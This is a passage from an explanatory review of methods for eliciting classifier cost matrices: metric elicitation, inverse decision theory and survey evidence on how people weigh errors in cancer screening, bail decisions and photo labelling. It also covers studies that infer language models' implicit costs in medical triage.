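Overall, the learned costs predicted 136 of the 150 choices, but Ali and colleagues point out that they had no simpler method to compare this result with. A rule that always picks the table with fewer missed cancers might have done as well. In the example with 3,200 patients, someone with a cost ratio of 7 who compares the tables for two random thresholds prefers the one with fewer misses 97% of the time. If the study's random pairs were similar, a high score shows that a participant cared more about misses than about false alarms, but barely helps distinguish a ratio of 7 from one of 31.

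With this tolerance, the search also can't return a ratio above 63, which corresponds to a threshold of 1/64 and is the result for a person who always chooses fewer misses. The next possible results are 31 and 20. Anyone who thinks a missed cancer is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm would be recorded at 63. When one error is much worse than the other, equal steps in the threshold produce very unequal steps in the ratio, and those are the cases in which a cost matrix matters most. Searching over the ratio itself, multiplying it by a fixed amount at each step, would avoid this.

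The interviews afterwards support the basic idea. All ten participants could say which error was worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse, and they found it easier to compare two tables than to name a number. However, some of the practice questions made them uncomfortable, perhaps because the flow chart ran in the opposite direction to the probabilities in those questions. After a few rounds they tended to look only at the flow charts. They asked for the percentage of cancers each program found, as well as the raw counts, and for a description of the harm each error would do to a patient, such as expense or distress.

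The study did not describe what follows a false alarm, which is a weakness because each participant had to imagine it. One may have pictured a second scan and another an operation, so part of the spread between 1.8 and 31 could come from different assumptions about the facts.

People can compare tables with two kinds of error, at least when they have charts and some practice. There is no comparable evidence for three classes, which have six kinds of error, let alone for ten. An algorithm will return a cost for every entry even if the person didn't understand the tables, so anyone who uses one needs a check like the 15 extra questions, preferably with pairs that are hard to predict.

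### Adding price and speed

A confusion matrix leaves out some things that matter when choosing a classifier, such as its price or response time. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues, 2025) adds these to the diagonal metric as extra terms, each with its own weight. The algorithm compares each extra term with accuracy on the first class, using the same kind of halving search. With a tolerance of 0.001, it took 120 questions for two classes and two extra terms, and 200 for three classes and three extra terms.

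Ordinary comparisons give only relative costs, which are not enough to decide matters such as whether to order the $50 blood test described earlier. Including money in the comparisons would help. If a hospital is indifferent between two programs, one of which costs $10,000 more and misses five fewer cancers each year, it values avoiding a miss at $2,000. The hospital can then convert the other relative costs to dollars.

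So far the method has worked only with simulated respondents and artificial data. It requires a curve showing how much accuracy a designer must give up for a lower price or a faster answer, and Bhateja and colleagues simply assumed a smooth one. They also assume that each extra unit of a feature is worth the same. This assumption fails for features such as the length of a chatbot's answers, where more detail helps at first and then becomes tedious. Because the method builds on the diagonal metric, it cannot distinguish between different wrong labels for the same class.

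### Real cases instead of tables

Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026), in *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, doubt that people without expertise in classification can compare abstract tables of proportions, so their procedure shows individual cases instead. It is for classifiers that may answer with a set of labels, such as "melanoma or mole", when one label would be too risky. In a cost matrix, each such set would be an extra row, like abstention.

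They want to know how much a person values a correct but vague answer. A single correct label is worth 1, and a set that leaves out the true class is worth 0. A set of s labels that includes the true class is worth

(θ + (1 − θ)/s) / s,

where θ is a number between 1 and 3 that describes the person's attitude. A correct pair is therefore worth (θ + 1)/4, which runs from 0.5 when θ is 1 to a full 1 when θ is 3. At θ = 1.4 it is worth 0.6. If only two classes are possible, the classifier should then name both whenever the likelier one has a probability below 60%.

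To find θ, the procedure compares a classifier that always gives a single label with a more cautious one that sometimes gives a pair of labels. It selects cases on which the two would be equally good if θ were in the middle of the remaining range. For θ = 2, a correct pair is worth 0.75. A single-label classifier that is right 80% of the time then ties with a cautious one that gives a correct single label 65% of the time and a correct pair 20% of the time, since 0.65 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.80. A person who prefers the cautious classifier must have a higher θ, and one who prefers the other must have a lower θ, so either answer halves the range.

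In tests on six datasets, each comparison needed between 4 and 12 cases, which seems manageable. The respondent was again simulated, and Lopes de Souza and colleagues name a study with real users as the obvious next step. Real users may not fit the formula, which gives every wrong answer a value of 0. A person may prefer a wrong pair of labels to a wrong single label, because the pair at least shows that the classifier was unsure. Someone looking at a photo of a car may also prefer a set of three vehicles to the shorter "car or animal".

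Real cases are easier to picture than tables, but they bring in details that the calculation ignores. If one of the ten cases is a melanoma labelled as a mole, a doctor may reject that classifier for that error alone, and the procedure will count her choice as a view about vagueness. Because θ is a single number, it cannot represent which confusions are worse than others. The researchers acknowledge that tasks with catastrophic errors would need separate values for different sets of labels.

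### Whom to ask

The learned costs depend on who answers the questions. In the breast-cancer study, a patient with a 20% chance of cancer would get a positive result under the costs of eight participants and a negative one under the costs of the other two. Hiranandani writes that his work leaves open who should be asked. Averaging the answers would hide the disagreement without resolving it. Costs could also be learned from people's past decisions, but someone would still have to choose whose decisions to use.

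Bhateja and colleagues worry that their algorithm learns the preferences of one practitioner, who may not bear the consequences. A doctor may favour a fast program because she wants to treat as many patients as possible, while each patient would prefer the most accurate one. They also warn that a practitioner could choose costs that suit him and then blame the algorithm. They propose a compulsory workshop about the other people affected, a survey that makes users think about their values beforehand, and a duty to explain to those affected how the tool works, but none of these gives patients any say in the practitioner's answers.

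Hiranandani suggests that an online company could instead treat all its users as the respondent. It would give two groups of users different classifiers and take the more engaged group's classifier as the preferred one. This is cheap, and nobody has to read a table. But engagement measures how much people use a product, which may have little to do with the harm an error does. If a photo app gave one user in a million an insulting label, average engagement would barely change, and the comparison would favour whichever version sorted other users' photos slightly better.

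## Inferring costs from decisions people have made

An observer can use a doctor's treatment decisions to infer how much worse she considers a missed heart attack than a needless treatment, without showing her a table of errors or asking her for a number. Statisticians call this approach inverse decision theory. Suppose the observer can estimate each patient's probability of a heart attack, and notices that the doctor treats patients from 10% upwards and sends the rest home. The threshold rule gives 10% for someone who considers a miss nine times as bad as a needless treatment, so her cost ratio appears to be 9.

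### Screening for cervical cancer

*Inverse decision theory* (Swartz, Cox and colleagues, 2006) was an early application. The researchers chose the method because it is often possible to estimate how accurate medical tests are, but hard to specify losses that cover both health and money. They studied how doctors find and treat precancerous lesions of the cervix. A woman first has a Pap smear, in which a laboratory examines cells from her cervix. If the result is positive, a doctor inspects the cervix through a magnifying instrument (a colposcopy). If the colposcopy is also positive, the doctor takes a tissue sample (a biopsy) and treats her only if the biopsy confirms disease.

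The researchers asked which costs would make this sequence the best one. Each alternative rules some costs out. Take the option of skipping the biopsy, and suppose that biopsies never err and that a share s of the women with a positive colposcopy are healthy. Treating all of them at once has an average cost of s · L, where L is the loss from treating a healthy woman. A biopsy costs b for every woman. The biopsy is therefore worth doing only if

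s · L > b, that is, L > b / s.

In an earlier conference abstract, *Using Inverse Decision Theory to Determine a C/B Ratio for Screening*, Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2004) used published accuracies and a sample of 624 women to put this border at L = 1.4b. If biopsies were perfect, this would imply that about 71% of the women at this stage were healthy. Anyone who insists on the biopsy must think a needless treatment is at least 1.4 times as bad as a biopsy.

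The abstract also gives a lower limit of 0.0862 for the cost-benefit ratio, which is the harm of a needless treatment divided by the benefit of a needed one. A miss is therefore at most 11.6 times as bad as a needless treatment. Swartz and colleagues concluded that the standard sequence has a high benefit relative to its cost, but their limit does not show this because it only sets a maximum for the benefit.

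Both limits assume that the standard sequence is the best one. The 2006 paper gave evidence that it was. In *Inverse decision theory with applications to screening and diagnosis*, the same team (Davies, Cox and colleagues, 2007) found that it probably was not, and that taking a biopsy from every woman with a positive smear would be better. If so, the limits need not reflect anyone's actual view of the costs. Davies and colleagues point out that the method is still useful in that case, because it gives the costs that would justify a practice and doctors can judge whether those are reasonable. But a designer who lacks a cost matrix may have little to judge them against.

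### How many decisions an observer needs

A fixed sequence of tests yields only limits on the costs. An observer can learn more from a person who decides many cases with different probabilities, and Laidlaw and Russell (2021) worked out how much more in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*. They first rescale the two error costs to add up to 1, which changes no decision. A false positive then costs c and a false negative 1 − c, so the matrix reduces to one number. That number is the decision threshold, FP / (FP + FN), so a person acts when the probability is at least c.

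To learn a decision-maker's cost matrix, an observer only has to find the probability at which she switches from holding back to acting. Any threshold between the highest probability at which she held back and the lowest at which she acted fits her decisions.

To be sure of c to within e, the observer needs at least one case in the band of width e just below c, and one in the band just above it. Let p_c be the density of cases near the threshold, so that a random case falls into a given band with probability p_c · e. The chance that m cases all miss that band is (1 − p_c · e)^m, which is at most exp(−m · p_c · e). To keep the chance of missing either band below δ, it is enough to observe

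m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c · e)

decisions. If the probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, p_c is 1, and finding c to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes 369 decisions. If a tenth as many cases lie near the threshold, it takes 3,689. Halving e doubles the number, whereas halving the error of an ordinary average takes four times as much data. The search is cheaper because one well-placed case on each side is enough. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no other method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

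Estimating the threshold to within one percentage point is precise enough when the threshold is 10%, because the cost ratio is then between 8.1 and 10.1. When the threshold is 1%, the same precision is nearly useless, because the ratio could be anything from 49 upwards. Narrowing the ratio to between 90 and 110 requires estimating the threshold to within 0.1 points, which takes ten times as many decisions at the same density.

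A threshold gives only a ratio, but people who can order more tests before deciding also show what errors cost relative to a test. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, a 2025 theory paper, sets the cost of one more observation to 1 and infers the cost of each error from the decisions one person makes in several environments. This could supply the outside price that a clinic needs when considering the $50 blood test described earlier. The method requires knowing how much testing the person does on average in each environment, and it assumes that the person stops testing at the best moment.

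### Why clear-cut cases reveal nothing

If every probability is 0 or 100%, everyone who prefers right answers to wrong ones makes the same decisions, whatever their costs. Laidlaw and Russell give the example of a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test for a dangerous disease, whom nobody would quarantine. If she has some symptoms and no test result, the decision depends on how an official weighs public health against freedom of movement. Laidlaw and Russell prove that without uncertainty, no method can reliably find c, however many decisions it uses.

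Easy cases have much the same effect. A doctor who treats everyone above 90% and nobody below 1%, and sees no patients in between, could have any cost ratio from 1/9 to 99. Patients near her threshold are the informative ones, and they are probably also the hardest for her to decide about.

### People who use only some of the information

A doctor in a busy emergency room may rely on blood pressure and heart rate and ignore the electrocardiogram. Suppose that 12% of patients with certain readings are having a heart attack, and she treats everyone with those readings. The electrocardiogram would show that the probability is 40% for some of them and 2% for the rest. An observer who assumes that she used it would infer from her treatment of the 2% group that the cost ratio is at least 49, while one who knows that she ignored it would infer only that the ratio is at least 7.3.

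Laidlaw and Russell prove that an observer who knows which information the person uses can find c as quickly as before by computing the probabilities from that information alone. The person must still make the best use of that information. If the observer does not know which information she uses, the number of decisions their guarantee requires grows with 1/e² instead of 1/e, so halving e roughly quadruples it. The number of decisions also grows with the number of facts she uses, but only slowly with the number available.

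That guarantee has a further condition, which is that rules based on different information must either agree completely or differ on a minimum share of cases. Laidlaw and Russell show what can go wrong without it. In their example, two measurements are always both positive or both negative, so a person makes the same decisions whether she acts on the first or the second. But c is 0.4 if she uses the first and 0.6 if she uses the second. These values give cost ratios of 1.5 and 0.67, so the observer cannot tell which error she considers worse.

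Assuming only that her decisions are close to the best ones does not help, because even unlimited data may then fail to determine c. Wrong decisions near the threshold add little cost, so a nearly optimal person may switch from one decision to the other at the wrong point.

### Mistaken beliefs look like severe costs

Suppose the doctor's cost ratio is 9, so she treats patients whose risk she believes to be at least 10%. But she overestimates the risk, and the patients she puts at 10% really have a risk of 5%. An observer who uses the true probabilities sees her switch at 5% and infers a cost ratio of 19. In general,

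inferred cost ratio = real cost ratio × (believed odds ÷ true odds),

where the odds are those at the point where she switches. Here that is 9 × (1/9 ÷ 1/19) = 19. If she exaggerates all odds by the same factor, her decisions match those of a well-informed doctor with a cost ratio of 19 on every patient, so more data cannot separate the two.

This matters little to someone who only wants to predict the doctor's decisions. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) makes this point about a woman's insurance choices: separating her beliefs from her preferences requires an assumption that her choices cannot confirm, but predicting those choices does not require the separation. A designer who wants a cost matrix does need to separate the two, because otherwise the program will reproduce the doctor's mistake about the facts as if it were one of her values. If a hospital combines the inferred ratio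 of 19 with a well-calibrated classifier, the program will choose treatment for a patient with a 7% risk. By the doctor's own values, measured in needless treatments, treating that patient has an expected cost of 0.93, against 0.63 for sending the patient home.

Some mistaken beliefs can be detected. Suppose 30% of the defendants a judge releases from one group fail to return to court, while only 20% of those she detains from another group would have failed to return. She cannot be applying one threshold to correct probabilities. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) gives conditions under which such mistakes are detectable, and a statistical test for them. Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes about the risk of misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. A judge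 who exaggerates every defendant's odds equally would not show this kind of inconsistency.

The same ambiguity affects Laidlaw and Russell's proposal to infer c separately for different groups, such as patients with and without insurance, and treat a difference as a sign of unfairness. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) notes that racial bias can come from preferences or from inaccurate stereotypes. A different threshold for Black defendants could reflect either, and the remedies differ. Courts also never learn what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the true probabilities are uncertain. Arnold and colleagues estimate them using the near-random assignment of cases to judges.

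### Asking for the beliefs separately

An observer could avoid the problem by asking decision-makers for their beliefs. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried this on language models, which can be asked the same question thousands of times. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, they gave four models medical cases involving heart disease, diabetes, fever and crying infants. They asked for the probability of disease in one conversation and, in another, whether to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. They then found the costs of a false positive, a false negative and a deferral that best explained the decisions, assuming that a model chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(−expected cost).

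The inferred costs, together with the stated probabilities, matched between 61% and 82% of each model's decisions, while the costs that the models reported matched only 24% to 58%. The comparison favours the inferred costs, because the researchers had fitted them to those decisions, but the gap is large for three of the four models. However, giving a model its own earlier probability changed the costs inferred from its decisions, even though its evidence was the same. The inferred costs therefore partly reflected how the researchers asked the question.

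Language models also allow a check that is impossible with people, in which a researcher tells the model what costs to use and compares them with the costs inferred from its decisions. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) did this with 18 model configurations and 1,248 versions of medical cases, where the decision was whether to send the patient to an emergency department. The stated cost ratios ranged from 1/100 to 100. For GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering, the inferred ratio closely matched the stated one over most of that range. For Claude models, the inferred ratio moved in the right direction but not as far, and for some smaller models without reasoning it hardly moved. A mismatch may mean that the model ignored the instruction rather than that the inference failed, but the close matches show that the method can recover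 known costs.

Yamin and colleagues also applied this method to ChatGPT Health, which sent only 48% of emergencies and about 10% of other cases to hospital in a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues. They attribute much of the failure to refer emergencies to the high cost the product implicitly gave to needless referrals, because the model reportedly behind it ranked patients by risk very well. But the product also caught fewer emergencies than that model's probabilities would allow at the same rate of false alarms, so no single cost ratio explains its behaviour.

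The probabilities a language model gives may not be the ones its decisions are based on. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) found that the probabilities given by six small models changed by about 16 to 24 percentage points, beyond random variation, when the question mentioned costs. Between a quarter and a half of the models' decisions contradicted the probability given in the same answer. Training reduced both problems. Similarly, a doctor may rate a heart attack as more likely when she is thinking about the consequences of missing it. If so, asking her beforehand would not reveal the belief behind her decision.

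### Liability, habit and full wards

Even correct beliefs do not guarantee that a threshold expresses the doctor's view of the harm to patients. She may count the risk of a lawsuit, which falls on her and is much greater after a missed heart attack than after a needless treatment. If she dreads it as much as ten needless treatments, a ratio of 9 becomes 19. The same decisions then have at least three explanations:

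| Why she switches at a true risk of 5% | Risk she believes | A miss, in needless treatments: harm to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| She considers a miss very serious | 5% | 19 |
| She overestimates the risk | 10% | 9 |
| She fears a lawsuit | 5% | 9 |

Limited resources can raise or lower the threshold. If a ward has ten free beds, a doctor may admit the ten patients at highest risk. The tenth may have a risk of 30% on a busy day and 8% on a quiet day. These thresholds imply cost ratios of 2.3 and 11.5, although the doctor's values are the same. The higher threshold may be right on the busy day, because each bed has another use, but it would be wrong to build it into a matrix for every day. Habit is harder to see in the data. The decisions of a doctor who follows a guideline to treat from 10% show at best what its writers thought, and they may have copied the figure from an older guideline.

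An observer can separate some of these influences by comparing decisions made as one of them varies, such as on busy and quiet days or before and after a change in liability law. A single set of records from one hospital will not be enough.

### More than two classes

Laidlaw and Russell analyse two classes and say that their results also apply to larger decisions, because a choice among many options reduces to choices between pairs. This assumes that adding a third option does not change which of the first two a person prefers. Anyone who minimises expected cost satisfies that assumption, but real people may not. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) reports an experiment in which 69 of about 300 people chose between pairs of lotteries exactly as expected-utility theory requires, but only 53 still did so when larger menus were included. In *Decision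 Making under Uncertainty*, Echenique, Imai and Saito (2019) found that most people's choices fit some consistent set of preferences but did not fit expected utility, which is the assumption used to infer costs.

There is also a mathematical obstacle. Reducing the options to pairs does not reduce the number of possible truths. In the lesion example from the first section, the choice between the labels "melanoma" (M) and "basal cell carcinoma" (B) depends on all three probabilities. M has the lower expected cost when

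20 · P(M) > 2 · P(B) + P(N),

where N is a benign mole. The observer has to locate a line instead of a point, and needs close decisions in at least two well-separated places along it. B beats N when 80 · P(M) + 10 · P(B) > 3 · P(N), which is a second line. Each line supplies two numbers, and a three-class matrix has five. The fifth would have to come from patients for whom the doctor wavers between M and N, but with these costs there are none. Whenever M and N tie, B is cheaper than both.

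As a result, these two matrices lead to the same label for every possible lesion:

| Prediction | First matrix: M | B | N | Second matrix: M | B | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 20 | 0 | 3 | 40 | 0 | 3 |
| N | 100 | 10 | 0 | 120 | 10 | 0 |

A doctor's labels, however many are recorded, cannot show whether she puts the cost of calling a melanoma a basal cell carcinoma at 20 or 40. The difference matters once the clinic adds a new option, such as referring the patient to a specialist at a fixed cost of 4. For the lesion in the first section, label B has an expected cost of 3.4 under the first matrix and 4.4 under the second, so the referral has the lowest expected cost only under the second matrix.

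Ten classes give 45 pairs of labels, and the border between each pair depends on nine numbers. To find these borders, an observer would need the probabilities of all ten classes for every case, and close decisions at nine or more different mixtures of probabilities along each border. If the records showed people choosing among three actions instead of ten labels, there would be only three borders to find, though each would still involve all ten classes.

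Some pairs of classes rarely produce close decisions. People who sort photographs almost never hesitate between a person and a gorilla, so their choices don't show how bad it is to confuse the two. Google's software did confuse them, so Google needed a cost for that error.

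## How reliable human judgements of error severity are

A designer can't work out from people's past decisions how bad it is to label a person a gorilla, so she has to ask them. She needs them to rank errors consistently, to judge consistently how many times worse one error is than another, and to agree with each other enough for one matrix to represent them all. There is better evidence that people rank errors reliably than that they judge these ratios reliably, but the classifier's decisions depend on the ratios.

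### What each question can measure

| Method | Example | What the answer gives |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | How serious is this error, from 1 to 6? | An order, and perhaps gaps |
| Paired comparison | Which of these two errors is worse? | An order, and gaps if people disagree |
| Ratio estimate | If a stolen bicycle counts as 10, how serious is this? | Ratios |
| Exchange question | How many false alarms would you accept to avoid one missed case? | One ratio |
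| Standard gamble | What risk of a missed cancer would you accept to avoid a certain needless biopsy? | One ratio |

Ratings show the differences in severity between errors if people treat all steps on the scale as equal. They do not show ratios, because the bottom of the scale does not necessarily mean "no harm". Differences would be enough for a cost matrix if people rated every cell, including the correct labels, because adding the same number to every entry does not change any decision. If a survey covers only the errors, we do not know which rating corresponds to no harm.

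Ratings also cluster at the top of the scale. *Error Aversions and Due Process* (Garrett and Mitchell, 2023) describes a survey in which 689 people used a scale from 1 to 6 to rate two mistakes a court can make. The average rating was 5.78 for convicting an innocent person and 5.10 for failing to convict a guilty one, and the most common rating for both was 6. Someone who thinks one of these errors is ten times as bad as the other can't express that on this scale.

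In paired comparisons, people choose the more severe of two items instead of giving numbers. Pina-Sánchez and Gosling (2022) prefer this approach for measuring how severe different criminal sentences are, using a method that Louis Thurstone published in 1927. In its usual form, the method converts the share of people who choose one item over the other into a distance. A share of 50% gives a distance of zero, 84% gives one unit and 98% gives two. The unit is the amount by which people's judgements vary, so the method needs some disagreement. If everyone says that a missed melanoma is worse than a needless biopsy, the distance between them could be any large number. Everyone also prefers a correct label to an error, so the method cannot measure how far each error is from zero, the severity of a correct label.

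In the standard gamble, a person chooses between a certain mild error and a gamble that leads to the severe error with probability p and to a correct result otherwise. The interviewer changes p until the person has no preference. At that point, the mild error costs p times as much as the severe one. A woman who would accept at most a 2% risk of a missed cancer to avoid a certain needless biopsy therefore has a cost ratio of 50. The answer also depends on her attitude to risk. If she dislikes gambling and accepts at most 1%, her ratio is 100, although her view of the two errors may be unchanged.

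The most direct question is how many false alarms a person would accept to avoid one missed case. If her answer is N, her cost ratio is N and her decision threshold is 1/(1 + N).

A ranking alone cannot replace these numbers. With two classes, knowing that a miss is worse than a false alarm shows only that the threshold is below 50%. With three, two matrices that rank the errors identically can lead to different decisions. The six errors in the first section's lesion matrix cost 2, 3, 4, 10, 20 and 100. If those costs are replaced with their ranks, 1 to 6, the expected costs for the same lesion become 2.55 for "melanoma", 1.85 for "basal cell carcinoma" and 0.90 for "mole". The rule then selects "mole" and sends the patient home, while the original costs selected "basal cell carcinoma".

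### How well people rank errors

The largest test of severity judgements concerns crimes rather than classifier errors. In 1977, interviewers told 60,000 adults that stealing a parked bicycle had a seriousness of 10 and asked them to score other crimes in proportion. Each person scored 25 crimes from a list of 204. The criminologists Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang had introduced this method, called ratio estimation, in the 1960s. *National Survey of Crime Severity* (Wolfgang, Figlio and colleagues, 1985), written for the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, reports the results.

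People from different groups tended to agree on how severe specific crimes were, and the ranking was mostly sensible. A bomb in a public building scored 24.5 if it hurt nobody, 43.9 if it killed one person and 72.1 if it killed 20. But a bomb that injured 20 people scored 30.5, less than the 33.0 for one that injured a single person. The report suggests this may have happened because no respondent saw all the crimes, so some people scored one of these bombs without seeing the other. A designer can avoid this by showing similar cases side by side.

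The way a question is asked can also create a ranking that people do not hold. Since 1985, the General Social Survey, a survey of American adults, has asked whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or to let a guilty one go free. Of those who chose, 74% said that convicting the innocent was worse. Garrett and Mitchell added a third answer, that the errors are equally bad, and asked more than 12,000 people. Of these, 61% called the errors equal, 25% thought false convictions worse and 14% thought false acquittals worse. Their question also differed by referring to harm to society, but the extra option probably explains most of the change. In another of their surveys, 63% still chose "equally bad" when they could also call either error "somewhat" or "much" more harmful.

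Taken literally, equal costs mean convicting anyone who is more likely guilty than not. The jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer puts the threshold at 10/11, or 91%. The answers do predict some behaviour. In one mock trial where everyone saw the same evidence, 58% of those most worried about false acquittals voted to convict, compared with 25% of those most worried about false convictions. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Beyond Protecting the Innocent* reports a follow-up study in which these attitudes also affected whether people would pick a suspect from a line-up, but had little to do with whether they would call the police about a stranger at a door. A cost learned from one decision may therefore not apply to another, even when the errors look alike.

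Asking people to divide a fixed number of errors between two types does not measure how much worse they consider one type than the other. Garrett and Mitchell asked people to divide 100 wrong verdicts a year between false convictions and false acquittals. The average answer was 39 false convictions and 61 false acquittals, a ratio of about 1.6. But anyone who considers false convictions even slightly worse, and wants the least total harm, should choose 100 false acquittals. A mixed answer makes sense only for someone who considers the errors equally bad or cares about more than the total, such as how the burden is shared between defendants and victims.

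### How stable the ratios are

Cancer screening offers a direct test of ratios, because researchers have asked people how many false positives they would accept for a given benefit.

| Study | Respondents | False positives accepted | In return for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz and colleagues | 479 US women | 500 or more (63% of women); 10,000 or more (37%) | One life saved |
| Boone and colleagues | 72 patients | 4,250 (median) | One more cancer found |
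| Boone and colleagues | 50 health professionals | 1,250 (median) | One more cancer found |
| Dennison and colleagues | 1,018 UK adults | About 11 | One fewer missed cancer |
| Dennison and colleagues | The same adults | About 140 | One fewer death |

Finding one more cancer saves at most one life, so people should accept fewer false positives for it than for avoiding a death. Yet Boone's patients accepted about thirty times as many false positives for finding one more cancer as Dennison's respondents accepted for avoiding a death.

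Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues (2000), in *US women's attitudes to false positive mammography results*, asked women by post how many false positives they would accept for each life saved, and 37% chose 10,000. The researchers estimated that screening saves between two and six lives for every 1,000 women screened over 12 years. At 10,000 false positives per life, each woman would have between 20 and 60 of them, although yearly screening would give her only 12 mammograms. The 37% therefore cannot have meant their answer as an exchange rate. They more likely meant that no number of false positives would matter, and 62% of the women said they did not want to take false positives into account when deciding about screening.

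Schwartz and colleagues checked whether the women accepted so many false positives because they could not imagine what one is like. Of the 76 respondents who had had a biopsy that found no cancer, 71% accepted 500 or more false positives per life saved and 39% accepted 10,000 or more, much the same as the other respondents. This is some evidence that a written description does not badly mislead people about this error. However, the 76 women answered after learning that they were healthy, and nobody had asked them the same question before their biopsies.

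In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013) asked respondents, most of them in person, to choose between two bowel scans. The more sensitive scan found 95% of cancers instead of 85%, which meant one more cancer for every 5,000 people screened, but it also sent more healthy people for a needless colonoscopy. The researchers varied the number of extra needless colonoscopies and recorded the highest number each respondent would accept. The patients' median was 4,250, the highest number offered, and 27 of the 72 patients set no limit. Since respondents had heard that a colonoscopy perforates the bowel in one patient in 500, the median patient accepted eight or nine perforations for each extra cancer found.

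The patients' ratio of 4,250 is extreme. It implies that anyone with more than a 0.024% chance of cancer should have a colonoscopy. On the study's figures, a person still has a 0.03% chance after a negative result from the ordinary scan, so they would need a colonoscopy whatever the scan showed, and the scan would be pointless. The professionals' ratio puts the threshold at 0.08%, so the scan would have some use, because a person with a negative result would not need a colonoscopy.

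The respondents may have been reacting to percentages rather than to numbers of people. The same patients accepted only 22 false positives for each extra polyp, a growth that can turn into cancer, which makes a cancer seem nearly 200 times as important as a polyp. Their answers were much closer in percentages. They let the share of healthy people wrongly flagged rise by 85 percentage points to find more cancers and by 55 to find more polyps. Most of the 200-fold difference arises because polyps are 125 times as common, so the same ten-point improvement in detection finds 125 times as many. The respondents saw both kinds of figure, and the study cannot separate their effects.

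*Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening* (Dennison, Wright and colleagues, 2026) used a discrete choice experiment, which infers the weight of each feature from a series of choices. Respondents chose nine times between two screening programmes and no screening. They saw each programme's numbers of deaths prevented, false positives, missed cancers and other outcomes per 1,000 people. The published weights, which are rounded, make a missed cancer about 11 times as bad as a false positive. This ratio is lower partly because respondents saw deaths separately, so the harm of a missed cancer did not have to include deaths.

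The ratio may also reflect the ranges offered. The programmes had up to 500 false positives and up to 50 missed cancers, so people who treated "a lot" of either as equally bad would produce a ratio of 10. The average also hides that only about a quarter of respondents clearly weighed benefits against harms. About two-thirds belonged to groups that would very probably choose screening even if it prevented no cancers or deaths. No cost ratio explains that choice, since such a programme would bring only errors. These people may value the reassurance of a test, or may not have believed the figures. The choices also predicted real behaviour badly, implying that between 9% and 50% of people would attend breast screening, when about 70% do.

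In the crime survey too, scores rose far more slowly than the harm. The first death in the bombing added 19.4 points to the score, and the next 19 deaths together added 28.2, or about 1.5 each. *Measuring Crime Seriousness* (Parton, Hansel and Stratton, 1990) raises the more basic doubt that as many as a quarter of the respondents may not have given ratios at all. People's insensitivity to quantity does limited damage to a cost matrix if they judge one error at a time, because the program can multiply by the number of errors. It does more damage to exchange questions, which rely on people feeling the difference between 500 false alarms and 5,000.

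What researchers emphasise also changes people's answers. When respondents in the bowel-scan study accepted even the highest number of false positives, the researchers showed them a few minutes of extra slides about the harms. For cancer, 16 of the 47 people who saw these slides then set a limit on the number of false positives they would accept.

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from doing nothing. It should make people strict about needless biopsies, which come from acting, and lenient about missed cancers. The screening studies all found the opposite, so a designer who lowered every stated cost of a false positive to correct for omission bias would probably make these ratios worse.

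### Harms that only people's reactions reveal

*Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), a study of errors in photo search, provides the best argument for considering intuitions as well as measured consequences, even though the numbers people give are unstable. The researchers showed 600 people a page of search results with mistakes in it. Some people saw women wrongly labelled with "oven", which fits a stereotype. Others saw men with that label, or women wrongly labelled with "bowl", which fits none. Afterwards, the three groups did not differ reliably in their beliefs about women, their attitudes or the way they described new pictures.

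The researchers then asked another 100 people how personally harmful they found each kind of error, from 0 to 9. Women rated errors that fitted a stereotype 1.06 points higher than neutral ones, while men rated the two kinds almost the same. A designer who considered only how errors change beliefs and behaviour would give "oven" and "bowl" the same cost, and would miss that women find one of them more demeaning. Wang and colleagues count such feelings as a harm in themselves, comparable to the harm of repeated small insults.

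The first experiment may have missed a real effect, because one page of results cannot show what years of such errors do to people's beliefs. In the second, each person rated several kinds of error, which made the contrast obvious and may have encouraged people to report a difference. A gap of about one point on a rating scale also doesn't establish how many times worse one error is than another, since it could be between 1 and 2 or between 7 and 8.

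Asking people also corrects experts' intuitions. Earlier researchers had assumed that a program reinforces stereotypes when it wrongly adds forks to pictures of women and keyboards to pictures of men. Wang and colleagues asked 80 people about 80 everyday objects. Only one of 26 people linked forks with women and none of 15 linked keyboards with men, while 21 of 23 linked handbags with women. Only 13 of the objects seemed stereotypical to more than half of the people asked about them.

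Ratings in the crime survey depended on more than the number of deaths. A factory that kills 20 people by knowingly polluting a city's water scored 39.1, below a bomb that kills one. A parent who beats a child to death scored 47.8, above the same bomb. These differences seem to reflect intention and betrayal. Some of this should not carry over to a classifier, which has no intentions, but labelling a person "gorilla" harms them because of the word's history, whatever caused the error.

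Reactions can also express prejudice. In a further study of 300 people, Wang and colleagues included errors that go against a stereotype, such as "skirt" on a picture of a man. Men found these errors more harmful than ones that fitted a stereotype, and the difference came mainly from items people wear, such as lipstick. The researchers suggest that this may come from a sense of threatened masculinity or from hostility to transgender people and that, if so, designers should give such reactions less weight. This is defensible, but the matrix then reflects the designer's moral judgement as well as what people feel, so she ought to say which answers she discounted and why.

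### Where groups disagree

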